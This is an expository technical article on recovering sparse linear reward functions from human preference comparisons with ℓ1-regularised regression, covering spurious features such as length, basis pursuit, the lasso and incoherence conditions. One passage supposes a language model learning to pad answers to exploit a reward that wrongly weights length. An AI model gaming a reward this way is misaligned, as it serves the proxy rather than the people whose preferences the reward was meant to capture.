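# Recovering a sparse reward function from preference comparisons with ℓ1-regularised regression

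## Rewards, feature differences and the recovery problem

A reward function assigns a number to each option, such as an answer from a language model or a robot's path across a room, with higher numbers for better options. Engineers seldom know how to write such a function down, and people who can judge the options find it easier to pick the better of two than to put a number on each. Preference learning uses many of these choices to infer a reward function that would explain them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

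A reward function can fit the choices and still depend on the wrong features. If the more accurate answer in each pair also tends to be the longer one, a reward for length will fit the choices about as well as a reward for accuracy. This problem gets worse as the number of candidate features grows. Assuming that only a few of them matter might reduce it, and a large body of statistics deals with finding a few relevant variables among many.

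### A linear reward with few non-zero coefficients

Describe each option by a list x of d numbers, its features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, take the reward to be linear in them:

r(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The features are known, but the coefficients θ are not. A linear reward can still represent curved preferences, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. For example, if people care less about each extra word, the analyst can use the logarithm of the word count as a feature. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends the linearity assumption on these grounds, following a 2000 argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and adds that people can read a linear reward term by term. The linear form also applies to behaviour over time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots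 that learn from human choices, each feature of a trajectory is the sum of that feature over the trajectory's states, so the trajectory's reward is linear too.

The second assumption is that most entries of θ are zero. The sparsity s is the number of non-zero entries, and the support is the set of features with non-zero entries. Yao and colleagues motivate this assumption with the example of a smartphone buyer. A phone has thousands of attributes, but the buyer decides based on price, camera quality and interface design, and hardly cares where the phone was made.

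Sparsity is a popular assumption, but direct evidence for it is limited. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes it as a belief about real-world rewards. Its simulated mushroom-picking task sets the number of features that matter to one, three or all six, so the simulation can measure how much sparsity helps but not how common it is. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) offers more direct evidence. In that study, 50 raters assessed why other people had made their choices. They selected "other reason(s)" in 8.35% of cases, from which the paper concludes that 21 categories of preference cover over 90% of real ones. But the raters were picking from a list, and a reason that seemed plausible to them may not be why the other person made the choice.

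In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learned features from the data, training a network to re-express the difference between two answers through 32 readable features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. The feature differences are sparse within each pair, but a reward could still put weight on all 32 features. The methods below need θ itself to be sparse, with many weights equal to zero, and whether it is depends on which features the analyst starts from.

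### What a comparison can measure

Take two options with feature vectors x₁ and x₀. Their reward difference is

r(x₁) − r(x₀) = ⟨θ, x₁⟩ − ⟨θ, x₀⟩ = ⟨θ, x₁ − x₀⟩

The reward difference depends on the two options' features only through their difference, z = x₁ − x₀. So if choices depend on the reward difference, two pairs with the same z carry the same information about θ, even if the options are very different. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, define equivalent queries this way for pairs of trajectories. The feature differences of n pairs form the rows of the n × d design matrix Z. The Gram matrix Σ = ZᵀZ/n describes how the feature differences vary together.

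Subtraction permanently removes some information. A constant added to every reward cancels, as does any feature that the prompt fixes, such as its topic or language. Both answers share the feature's value, so its column in Z contains only zeros and no number of comparisons will reveal its coefficient. The same problem arises when the answers in every pair happen to match on a feature. Movva and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which both answers in each pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones. Annotators may care a great deal about this distinction, but its coefficient cannot be estimated from that dataset.

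Correlations between attributes of answers to the same prompt survive. Suppose both answers come independently from the same distribution given the prompt, and let C be the covariance matrix of the features within that prompt. Covariances of independent quantities add, and the minus sign disappears on squaring:

Cov(x₁ − x₀ | prompt) = C + C = 2C

The factor of two cancels in every correlation. If length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6 across answers to a given prompt, then differences in length and differences in accuracy also have a correlation of 0.6. The difference has mean zero in this set-up, so the Gram matrix converges to twice the average of C over prompts as the number of pairs grows.

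Two features can look unrelated over a whole pool of answers even though their differences within prompts are correlated. Suppose length and accuracy each have variance 1 within a prompt, with covariance 0.6. Suppose their averages also have variance 1 across prompts, but with covariance −0.6, because requests for long essays draw more errors than requests for a date. The two covariances cancel over the whole pool, so length and accuracy are uncorrelated there, but the feature differences still have a correlation of 0.6 (own calculation). A check for correlated features in a preference dataset should therefore use the differences, since those are the data the regression uses.

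If the two answers come from different models, A and B, the within-prompt covariance of the feature difference becomes C_A + C_B, and any gap between the models' average features adds to the Gram matrix. If one model's answers are both more accurate and longer on average, this gap further strengthens the correlation between accuracy and length.

### Reward differences and binary choices

The simplest data to analyse would be noisy readings of the reward difference itself:

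y = ⟨θ, z⟩ + noise

This is ordinary linear regression. With no noise, d linearly independent feature differences determine θ exactly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a linear reward needs relatively few comparisons in principle. It warns that practitioners should expect to need many more, because they usually don't know whether the reward is linear or which comparisons to pick.

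Annotators rarely report such numbers, but some datasets contain similar ones. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations, participants scored up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, regressed 29,347 of these scores on features of the answers, with a separate intercept for each conversation. Like differencing, the intercepts remove whatever the answers in a conversation share, including how generously the participant tends to score.

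Most preference data consist of choices, each worth at most one bit. The usual model for them, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend on the reward difference:

P(x₁ preferred to x₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−⟨θ, z⟩/σ))

Here σ sets how random the choices are. The formula follows from a random utility model in which a person adds an independent random disturbance, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each option's reward and picks the larger total. With σ = 1, the chance of choosing the better option is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2, and equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing either. Doubling both θ and σ changes no probability, so analysts fix σ by convention. Noise in the choices helps recover the scale of the reward. As Drago and colleagues point out, perfectly consistent choices leave both the scale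 and the constant undetermined, because they show only which option is better and not by how much. The section on binary choices covers how much accuracy is lost because each comparison gives only one bit.

The model can also be wrong about how people choose between clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit with a clip of a car that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards so far, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second, because they judge the driving and can see what comes next. For such data the difference in summed features is the wrong regressor, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the error.

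Ordinary reward models contain a regression of this form. A developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer with a "head" that outputs one number, the reward. If the rest of the network stays frozen, its final activations are the features x, the head's weights are θ, and training on choices is logistic regression on feature differences. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, with the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, d is 2,048. If the developer trains the whole network, as is also common, the features change too, and the linear theory describes only the step from features to reward.

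### Three things one might want to recover

Write θ̂ for the estimated coefficients. One aim is to predict reward differences accurately on pairs like those in the data. Yao and colleagues measure this by the average squared error over the pairs, which works out as

(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨θ̂ − θ, zᵢ⟩² = (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)

where the first Σ is a sum over pairs and the second is the Gram matrix. A more demanding aim is accurate coefficients, a small value of ‖θ̂ − θ‖², with no weighting by the data. The third is the correct support: θ̂ is non-zero on exactly the features where θ is.

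People often treat a claim about one of these as a claim about another. An example with two features shows the difference. Let the first feature be accuracy and the second length, and let the true reward be θ = (1, 0). Both feature differences have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The table gives the errors of four candidate estimates (own calculation).

| Estimate (accuracy, length) | Prediction error | Squared coefficient error | Support |
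|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.10 | 2 | wrong |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.025 | 0.5 | wrong |
| (0.98, 0.02) | 0.00004 | 0.0008 | wrong |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | correct |

The estimate in the first row rewards only length and ignores the only feature that affects the true reward, yet its prediction error is just a tenth of the variance of the true reward differences. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, it ranks about 90% of pairs correctly. The only estimate with the correct support predicts worst of the four, because its coefficient on the right feature is half the true value. The estimate in the third row is excellent for practical purposes, but it gives length a nonzero coefficient.

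If an answer is padded with filler, the feature difference between the padded and unpadded versions is (0, 1). The true reward difference is 0, but the length-only estimate is 1, which predicts that people will choose the padded answer 73% of the time. A held-out sample of the old pairs would never have exposed this error. A language model trained against the estimated reward would quickly learn to pad its answers, since adding words is easier than adding accuracy. The correlation of 0.95 held among the answers people happened to compare, and it need not hold once training changes the answers.

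Drago and colleagues make a related distinction between identifying a reward and finding a good policy, or rule for acting. Finding a good policy requires an accurate reward only in the situations the agent visits. A reward that people want to inspect or use in a new setting must also be accurate in other situations.

### Causal and spurious features

In the example, accuracy is a causal feature, meaning that the true reward depends on it and its coefficient is therefore not zero. Length is a spurious feature because its coefficient is zero but it is associated in the data with a causal feature or with the labels. A feature with a zero coefficient and no such association is irrelevant, and much easier to discard. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for language model answers in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which introduced the Crome training method.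 Their causal attributes include factuality and relevance, their spurious attributes include length and formatting, and the true reward depends only on the causal attributes. They also assume that if other people labelled other answers, the link from causal attributes to reward would stay the same, while correlations involving spurious attributes might change.

In real data, length is hard to place on one side or the other. Of the features Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM, length had the strongest association with scores, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry regression of these votes and found that length was the dominant style factor. In *Does Sentiment Matter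 Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later ran the same type of regression and estimated a coefficient of 0.2381 for length, compared with 0.0290 for headers, the largest of the formatting coefficients.

Perhaps people simply like long answers, in which case length has a causal effect on the reward behind their votes, even if developers wish otherwise. Or length may stand in for something the regression left out. Li and colleagues raise this second possibility, giving the example of an answer that becomes both longer and better by setting out its reasoning. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the preference would have been at equal length by setting the length difference to zero in a fitted regression. That is a sensible correction, but it depends on the regression having captured the effect of length correctly. Movva and colleagues, who also control for length, say they cannot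 be sure their features cause anyone's choice.

No estimator can fix some of these problems, because the missing feature is not in the list or the labels favour length. Suppose instead that the list is complete, the reward is linear and sparse, and the choices follow the reward up to noise. When do comparisons reveal which features the reward depends on? With fewer pairs than features, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit even noiseless reward differences exactly, so a good fit does not identify the right vector, and we need a further rule to choose among them.

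## How an ℓ1 constraint selects features

If the reward is sparse, the obvious rule is to take the vector with the fewest non-zero coefficients among all those that fit the data. Write y for the list of n reward differences and ‖θ‖₀ for the number of non-zero entries in θ. For exact reward differences, the rule is

minimise ‖θ‖₀ subject to Zθ = y

Statisticians call this ℓ0 estimation. The version for noisy data, which finds the best-fitting vector with at most s non-zero entries, is also called best subset selection.

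### The cost of finding the sparsest fit

The direct way to select s features is to try every subset of that size. If 10 of the 2,048 features in Yao and colleagues' Llama experiment mattered, there would be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ subsets to try (own calculation). Yao and colleagues therefore treat the ℓ0 estimator, which requires this search, as only a theoretical benchmark.

Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) proved in *Variable Selection is Hard* that no efficient alternative to trying every subset works in general, assuming a standard hypothesis about computational complexity. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The result holds even if an exact sparse fit is guaranteed to exist and the algorithm may use somewhat more features than that fit does and leave some error.

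This worst-case result leaves open that many design matrices are easy. Suppose the columns of Z are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Then, as Tibshirani (1996) points out in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, the best subset of size s consists of the s features with the largest least-squares coefficients in absolute value, so finding it takes no search. A fast method could find the sparsest fit for favourable matrices and fail on the others, and ℓ1 methods behave roughly this way.

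### Basis pursuit

The ℓ1 approach replaces the number of non-zero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values, ‖θ‖₁ = |θ₁| + … + |θ_d|. For exact data it solves

minimise ‖θ‖₁ subject to Zθ = y

Chen, Donoho and Saunders named this problem basis pursuit in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (2001, first published in 1998). They wanted to write a signal, such as a snippet of sound, as a combination of a few waveforms from a collection with many more waveforms than the signal has samples. In preference learning, the list of reward differences replaces the signal, and the columns of Z replace the waveforms.

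Among penalties of the form |θ₁|^q + … + |θ_d|^q, the sum of absolute values (q = 1) is the closest to a count of the non-zero coefficients that keeps the problem tractable. The penalty approaches this count as q approaches 0, while q = 2 gives ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. Tibshirani notes that q = 1 is the smallest value for which the set of vectors with a penalty below a given limit is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Convexity prevents an algorithm from getting stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

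Basis pursuit is also a linear program, so fast solvers exist for it. If we write each coefficient as a difference of two non-negative numbers, θⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ, the problem is to minimise the sum of all the u's and v's subject to Z(u − v) = y. As Chen and colleagues explain, a linear program of this form always has an optimal solution with at most n non-zero entries, one per equation. With 500 pairs and 2,048 features, such a solution would have at least 1,548 zero coefficients.

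This guarantee holds for any y, even when the true reward uses all 2,048 features. So a sparse solution from basis pursuit is no evidence that the true reward is sparse.

The choice of norm can change which features a solution uses. If a single pair has feature difference (2, 1) and reward difference 2, every vector θ with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fits it. Of these vectors, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares and uses both features, while (1, 0) has the smallest ℓ1 norm and uses only the first (own calculation).

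Basis pursuit selects the first feature here because its difference is larger, which depends on the units. If the analyst measured the second feature in units a tenth as large, the feature difference would be (2, 10) and basis pursuit would choose (0, 0.2) instead. Analysts therefore usually scale the columns to equal length first. With a single pair, scaling would leave the two features tied, which is reasonable because one comparison is not enough to distinguish them.

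### The lasso for noisy reward differences

When the reward differences contain noise, an exact fit reproduces the noise too. Tibshirani's lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", accepts some error and limits the ℓ1 norm:

minimise ‖y − Zθ‖² subject to ‖θ‖₁ ≤ t

Chen and colleagues proposed a version with a penalty in place of the limit:

minimise ½‖y − Zθ‖² + λ‖θ‖₁

The penalised and constrained problems have the same set of solutions. Suppose θ̂ solves the penalised problem for some λ, and set t = ‖θ̂‖₁. Any vector within this limit that fitted the data better would also have a lower penalised objective, which contradicts the choice of θ̂. Conversely, every limit t tight enough to worsen the fit corresponds to some λ. This correspondence depends on the data, so a fixed λ implies a different limit in each dataset. As λ shrinks to zero, the error shrinks too, and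 if an exact fit exists, the solution approaches that of basis pursuit.

The analyst still has to choose λ. For columns of length 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, Chen and colleagues recommend λ = σ√(2 log d), which is roughly the largest value that d readings of pure noise would produce. With d = 2,048 features, λ is 3.9σ (own calculation). Tibshirani instead estimates from the data which limit will give the best predictions, for example by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

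A lasso tuned for prediction tends to keep too many features. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, three of eight features mattered, neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5, and each dataset had only 20 observations. The lasso, tuned with an approximation to cross-validation, kept all three relevant features in 95.5% of runs but selected exactly those three in 2.5%. Best subset selection found exactly the right three more often, in 24% of runs, but it missed at least one of them in nearly half. The lasso was therefore much better than best subset selection at producing a shortlist for a person to check, but its non-zero coefficients were a poor guide to exactly which features were causal.

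His simulations also show how much wrongly assuming sparsity can increase error. When all eight features had the same modest coefficient, the median squared error was 2.30 for ridge regression, 4.87 for the lasso and 9.05 for best subset selection. When only one feature mattered and its coefficient was large, the order reversed, with 0.64 for best subset selection, 1.02 for the lasso and 3.53 for ridge regression. The lasso came second in both cases, which may be part of why it became popular.

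### Why some coefficients become exactly zero

With two features, the vectors with ‖θ‖₁ ≤ t form a square standing on one corner. Each corner lies on an axis, where one coefficient is zero. The vectors that fit the data equally well form ellipses around the least-squares estimate. The lasso solution is the point where a growing ellipse first touches the square, and this point is often a corner. The corresponding region for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners, so the ellipse will almost always touch it where both coefficients are non-zero. With three features, the square becomes an octahedron, with one non-zero coefficient at each corner and two along each edge.

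For an orthonormal design there is also an exact formula. The squared error then equals ‖Zᵀy − θ‖² plus a constant, so the problem splits into d separate problems with one coefficient each. Let a be the raw least-squares estimate of a coefficient and b its lasso estimate. Each problem is

minimise ½(a − b)² + λ|b|

If b is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives b = a − λ, which requires a to be greater than λ. If b is negative, it gives b = a + λ, which requires a to be less than −λ. If a lies between −λ and λ, neither case is possible and the minimum is at b = 0. So the lasso moves each raw estimate towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if it is already within λ of zero. This is called soft-thresholding.

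As a coefficient moves away from zero, the ℓ1 penalty immediately grows at a rate of λ, while the fit initially improves at a rate of |a|. If |a| is less than λ, the penalty grows faster than the fit improves, so the coefficient stays at zero. A squared penalty barely grows near zero, so ridge regression makes the coefficient nonzero whenever a is nonzero.

Suppose the raw estimates for three features are (0.9, 0.3, −0.05). The table shows what each method does to them (own calculation).

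| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Best subset of two features | (0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| Lasso with λ = 0.1 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
| Ridge with penalty 0.05‖θ‖² | (0.82, 0.27, −0.045) |

The lasso removes the third feature, but it also shrinks the coefficients of the other two by 0.1 each. One unit of the first feature is then worth four units of the second, compared with three in the raw estimates. A system that optimised this reward would give up too much of the second feature to gain some of the first. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to choose the features and then refit them by ordinary least squares, which here restores the coefficients to 0.9 and 0.3. Refitting cannot correct a wrong choice of features.

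With correlated features, the problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each feature, but a similar balance holds. At the lasso solution, the inner product of each selected feature's column with the residuals, the part of y that the fit leaves unexplained, equals λ or −λ. For every other feature, it lies between these values. Shrinkage therefore always leaves part of the relevant features' effect in the residuals, and the lasso can select an irrelevant feature correlated with them to fit that part. Correlation can also give a lasso coefficient the opposite sign to its least-squares estimate, as Tibshirani shows in an example with three features.

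### Sparse rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers applied ℓ1 penalties to rewards soon after the lasso appeared. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes how to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, without comparisons. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere explains all behaviour because it makes every action equally good.

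To choose among them, Ng and Russell set up a linear program that maximises the margin by which the agent's action in each state is better than the next-best action, minus a penalty of λ times the reward's ℓ1 norm. The program also limits the size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that the penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The margin term is essential because the penalty alone would make the reward zero everywhere. Preference regression doesn't need such a term, because any non-zero reward difference already rules out θ = 0.

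Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use sparsity differently in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. They study agents whose reward can change over time, and assume that it changes rarely. They minimise the number of time steps at which the reward differs from the one before, which is an ℓ0 problem. Its structure lets them solve it exactly in polynomial time. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and extends an interval backwards for as long as a single constant reward can explain the behaviour within it. It then starts a new interval, and repeats this until it reaches the first time step.

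"Sparse reward" can mean a reward that is non-zero in few states, one that changes few times, or one that depends on few features. Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from a small number of features, but in their setting the features are unknown, and their method minimises the rank of a matrix instead of an ℓ1 norm.

### When the sparsest fit is wrong

Now take two pairs of answers and three features: accuracy, completeness and length. The columns of the design matrix are

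- accuracy: (1, 0)
- completeness: (0, 1)
- length: (0.707, 0.707)

In each of the two pairs, one answer is longer than the other by 0.707. In the first pair, the longer answer is also more accurate by 1 and equally complete. In the second, it is more complete by 1 and equally accurate. Each feature's column of differences has norm 1, so no feature has an advantage from its units.

Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 1, 0), so people value accuracy and completeness equally and don't care about length. Both reward differences are then 1. If the true coefficients are instead (1, −1, 0), the reward differences are 1 and −1. In each case, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the differences exactly, and the table lists three of them (own calculation).

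| True coefficients | Exact fit (accuracy, completeness, length) | Non-zero entries | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 3 | 1.71 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.414) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (0, −2, 1.414) | 2 | 3.41 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0, −1.414) | 2 | 3.41 |

In the first case, basis pursuit chooses length alone, the one feature that people don't care about. An exhaustive search over subsets would have made the same choice, because length alone is also the sparsest fit. The error therefore comes from assuming that the sparsest explanation is the true one, not from the ℓ1 relaxation.

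In the second case, basis pursuit recovers the true coefficients. Minimising the number of features would not give a unique answer, because no single feature fits the data and three different vectors with two nonzero coefficients do.

The signs matter because the length column equals 0.707 times the accuracy column plus 0.707 times the completeness column. Raising the length coefficient by 1 and lowering the other two by 0.707 each therefore leaves the fit unchanged. When both of those are positive, this change reduces the ℓ1 norm by 0.414, so basis pursuit shifts weight to length until one of them reaches zero. When the accuracy coefficient is positive but the completeness coefficient is −1, the same change shrinks the first and increases the absolute value of the second by the same amount, so the norm rises by the 1 added to the length coefficient.

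With these columns, basis pursuit fails whenever the true coefficients on accuracy and completeness have the same sign, even if they aren't equal. For example, if the truth is (1, 0.5, 0), it returns (0.5, 0, 0.707), which drops completeness and halves the coefficient on accuracy (own calculation). Replacing accuracy with inaccuracy doesn't help, because it reverses the sign of the feature's correlation with length as well as the sign of its coefficient.

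Preference data are more likely to resemble the failing case. People presumably want answers to be both accurate and complete, and an answer that is better in either respect often takes more words. If length differences always followed the same formula, more pairs wouldn't help, because the same vectors would still fit all of them. A single pair that differed only in length would force the length coefficient to be 0, because the reward difference for that pair would be 0.

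Basis pursuit can still find the true features when another feature resembles a mixture of them, as long as the resemblance is not too close. Chen and colleagues compared it with matching pursuit, a greedy method that at each step adds the waveform that best matches the unexplained part of the signal. Their test signal was made of two waves with nearly the same frequency, and the collection of waveforms to choose from also contained the frequencies in between. Matching pursuit first picked one of these in-between frequencies, which resembled both true ones as length resembles both accuracy and completeness, and used its later steps to correct the mistake.

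Basis pursuit found the two true frequencies, even though both had positive coefficients. The in-between wave resembled their sum but did not match it exactly, and any combination that used this wave and others to match the sum had a larger ℓ1 norm than the true coefficients. The design matrix determines how close such a resemblance can be before ℓ1 fails, and incoherence is the simplest way to measure this.

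## Incoherence and related conditions on the design matrix

Several conditions limit how closely the columns of a design matrix may resemble one another or linear combinations of one another, and they guarantee different things. With some design matrices, the lasso can estimate the coefficients accurately but still select the wrong features.

### Mutual coherence

Scale every column of the design matrix to length 1 and call the columns Z₁, …, Z_d. The mutual coherence μ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different columns:

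μ = max |⟨Zⱼ, Zₖ⟩| over all j ≠ k

The coherence μ is 0 if all columns of Z are at right angles and 1 if two of them are identical up to sign. Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of a row of Z, which leaves every inner product between columns unchanged, so the order in which the analyst lists the answers has no effect on μ. The order would matter if the analyst first subtracted each column's mean, as people usually do when computing correlations.

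David Donoho and Michael Elad published the classical recovery theorem in 2003. Suppose the data contain no noise, so y = Zθ, and θ has s non-zero entries. If

s < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then basis pursuit returns exactly θ, whichever s features matter and whatever their coefficients. Joel Tropp showed in 2004 that the same condition is enough for orthogonal matching pursuit, a version of matching pursuit that refits all its chosen coefficients at every step.

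The proof is short. Any other exact fit has the form θ + h with Zh = 0. Taking the inner product of Zh with column j gives

hⱼ = −Σ ⟨Zⱼ, Zₖ⟩hₖ, summing over k ≠ j

so |hⱼ| ≤ μ(‖h‖₁ − |hⱼ|), which rearranges to |hⱼ| ≤ ‖h‖₁ · μ/(1 + μ). No single entry of h can hold more than this share of its ℓ1 norm. The s entries on the support together hold at most s times as much, which is less than half when s is below the limit. Adding h to θ can reduce the ℓ1 norm by at most the part of h on the support, and it increases the norm by the whole of the part off the support. The second part is larger, so every other exact fit has a larger ℓ1 norm than θ.

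In the example with accuracy, completeness and length, μ = 0.707 and the limit is 1.21, so the theorem guarantees recovery only when a single feature matters, but the reward depended on two. The theorem does not take signs into account, so it gives the same result for the case in which basis pursuit failed and the one in which it succeeded.

The theorem covers s features only if μ is below 1/(2s − 1), which is 0.33 for two features, 0.2 for three and 0.053 for ten (own calculation). If differences in length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.6, as in an earlier example, the theorem covers only one feature, even if all other pairs of features are uncorrelated.

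### From small correlations to a bound on the error

Theorems for noisy data usually state the condition in terms of the Gram matrix Σ = ZᵀZ/n. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, require every entry of Σ to be close to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix I:

max |Σ − I| ≤ 1/(32s)

The 32 looks arbitrary, but it comes directly out of the proof. Let ε be the noise, let h = θ̂ − θ be the error of the lasso, and write h_S for the entries of h on the true support and h_R for the rest. Rigollet and Hütter write the lasso as

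minimise (1/n)‖y − Zθ‖² + 2τ‖θ‖₁

which is the earlier version with λ = nτ. The argument below follows theirs with slightly tighter bookkeeping.

The first step shows that the error lies mostly on the support. The lasso solution has an objective no larger than that of the true θ. Writing out both objectives and cancelling the common terms gives

hᵀΣh ≤ (2/n)⟨ε, Zh⟩ + 2τ(‖θ‖₁ − ‖θ̂‖₁)

Suppose τ is large enough that |⟨Zⱼ, ε⟩|/n ≤ τ/2 for every feature j. The noise term is then at most τ‖h‖₁. The difference between the two norms is at most ‖h_S‖₁ − ‖h_R‖₁, because θ is zero off the support. Together these give

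hᵀΣh ≤ 3τ‖h_S‖₁ − τ‖h_R‖₁

The left side can't be negative, so ‖h_R‖₁ ≤ 3‖h_S‖₁. Statisticians call this the cone condition, because the vectors that satisfy it form a cone.

The second step shows that an error in this cone must visibly change the predictions. Let m be the largest entry of Σ − I in absolute value. Then

hᵀΣh = ‖h‖² + hᵀ(Σ − I)h ≥ ‖h‖² − m‖h‖₁²

In the cone, ‖h‖₁ ≤ 4‖h_S‖₁, and a vector with s entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √s times its length. So ‖h‖₁² ≤ 16s‖h‖², and

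hᵀΣh ≥ (1 − 16sm)‖h‖²

If m ≤ 1/(32s), the bracket is at least ½. The 32 is therefore twice the 16 that the cone produces.

Combining the two steps gives ‖h‖² ≤ 2hᵀΣh ≤ 6τ‖h_S‖₁ ≤ 6τ√s‖h‖, and hence

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ 36sτ²

Rigollet and Hütter use a constant of 64. The penalty τ must exceed the largest of d noise terms, so it is of order σ√(log d/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The squared coefficient error is then of order sσ² log d/n. Doubling the number of pairs halves this bound, which grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

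### The scale of the columns

Unlike mutual coherence, the entrywise condition does not normalise the columns. It also applies to the diagonal of Σ, whose entries are the mean squares of the feature differences. For s = 10, each diagonal entry must lie within about 0.003 of 1.

The entrywise condition can easily fail even when the features are unrelated. In their simulations, Yao and colleagues draw every feature of every option independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The difference between two such draws has a mean square of 1/6, so the diagonal of Σ is about 0.17 and the condition fails for every s (own calculation). Multiplying every feature by √6 fixes the diagonal and divides every coefficient by √6. The failure is harmless here, but it means one can't check the condition without knowing the features' units.

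Scaling is more of a problem for features that rarely differ between the two answers. Suppose the answers differ on some feature in only 1% of pairs, by one unit each time. Its mean square is 0.01, so the analyst must multiply the column by 10. An error of 0.1 in the scaled coefficient is then an error of 1 in the original one (own calculation). Because the theorem bounds the error in the scaled coefficients, it gives only a loose bound on the original coefficient of a feature that rarely differs.

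Diagonal entries near 1 also make the average squared length of a feature difference about d, because that average is the sum of the entries. For 2,048 features, the typical length is about 45. This matters for binary choices because Yao and colleagues' bounds for them depend on the maximum length of a feature difference.

### Restricted eigenvalues and restricted isometry

The proof used the entrywise condition only to show that hᵀΣh is at least half of ‖h‖² for errors in the cone. Rigollet and Hütter point out that one can simply assume this instead. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires a number κ > 0 such that

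hᵀΣh ≥ κ‖h‖² whenever ‖h_R‖₁ ≤ 3‖h_S‖₁

for every set S of at most s features. Bickel, Ritov and Tsybakov (2008), in *Simultaneous analysis of Lasso and Dantzig selector*, introduced assumptions of this type. The word "restricted" is essential. With fewer pairs than features, some non-zero h always has hᵀΣh = 0, so no such bound can hold for all vectors. The condition asks only that no such h lies in the cone.

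Yao and colleagues assume this condition for feature differences, with κ = ½, and mention entrywise incoherence as a stronger alternative. Their κ depends on units in the same way the diagonal does.

The constant 3 in the cone condition comes from a choice of penalty. In *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) give the general constant as (λ + λ₀)/(λ − λ₀), where λ is the penalty and λ₀ is the smallest penalty that controls the noise. It equals 3 when λ is twice λ₀ and grows without limit as λ approaches λ₀. Without noise, λ₀ is 0 and the constant is 1.

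This matters in the example with three features, where raising the weight on length by 1 and lowering the other two weights by 0.707 each changes no prediction. If length is the only relevant feature, the total change off the support is 1.41 times the change on it. This change is outside the noiseless cone, consistent with the coherence theorem, but inside the cone with constant 3, so the restricted eigenvalue condition fails for this matrix even when s = 1 (own calculation).

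Van de Geer and Bühlmann also study a slightly weaker requirement, the compatibility condition, which replaces ‖h‖² with ‖h_S‖₁²/s. This condition is enough to bound the prediction error and the sum of the absolute coefficient errors. For losses other than squared error, *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (Negahban et al., 2010) uses an analogous condition, restricted strong convexity, which requires the loss to curve upwards in the relevant directions. The logistic loss for binary choices needs a condition of this kind.

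An older condition comes from signal processing. Candès and Tao (2005), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, define the restricted isometry constant δ_s as the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖v‖² ≤ vᵀΣv ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖v‖²

holds for every vector v with at most s non-zero entries. If δ_s is small, any s columns behave almost as if they were at right angles. Candès and Tao proved that basis pursuit recovers every s-sparse vector if δ_s plus two related constants, which limit the overlap between combinations of separate groups of columns, is below 1. This is the restricted isometry property.

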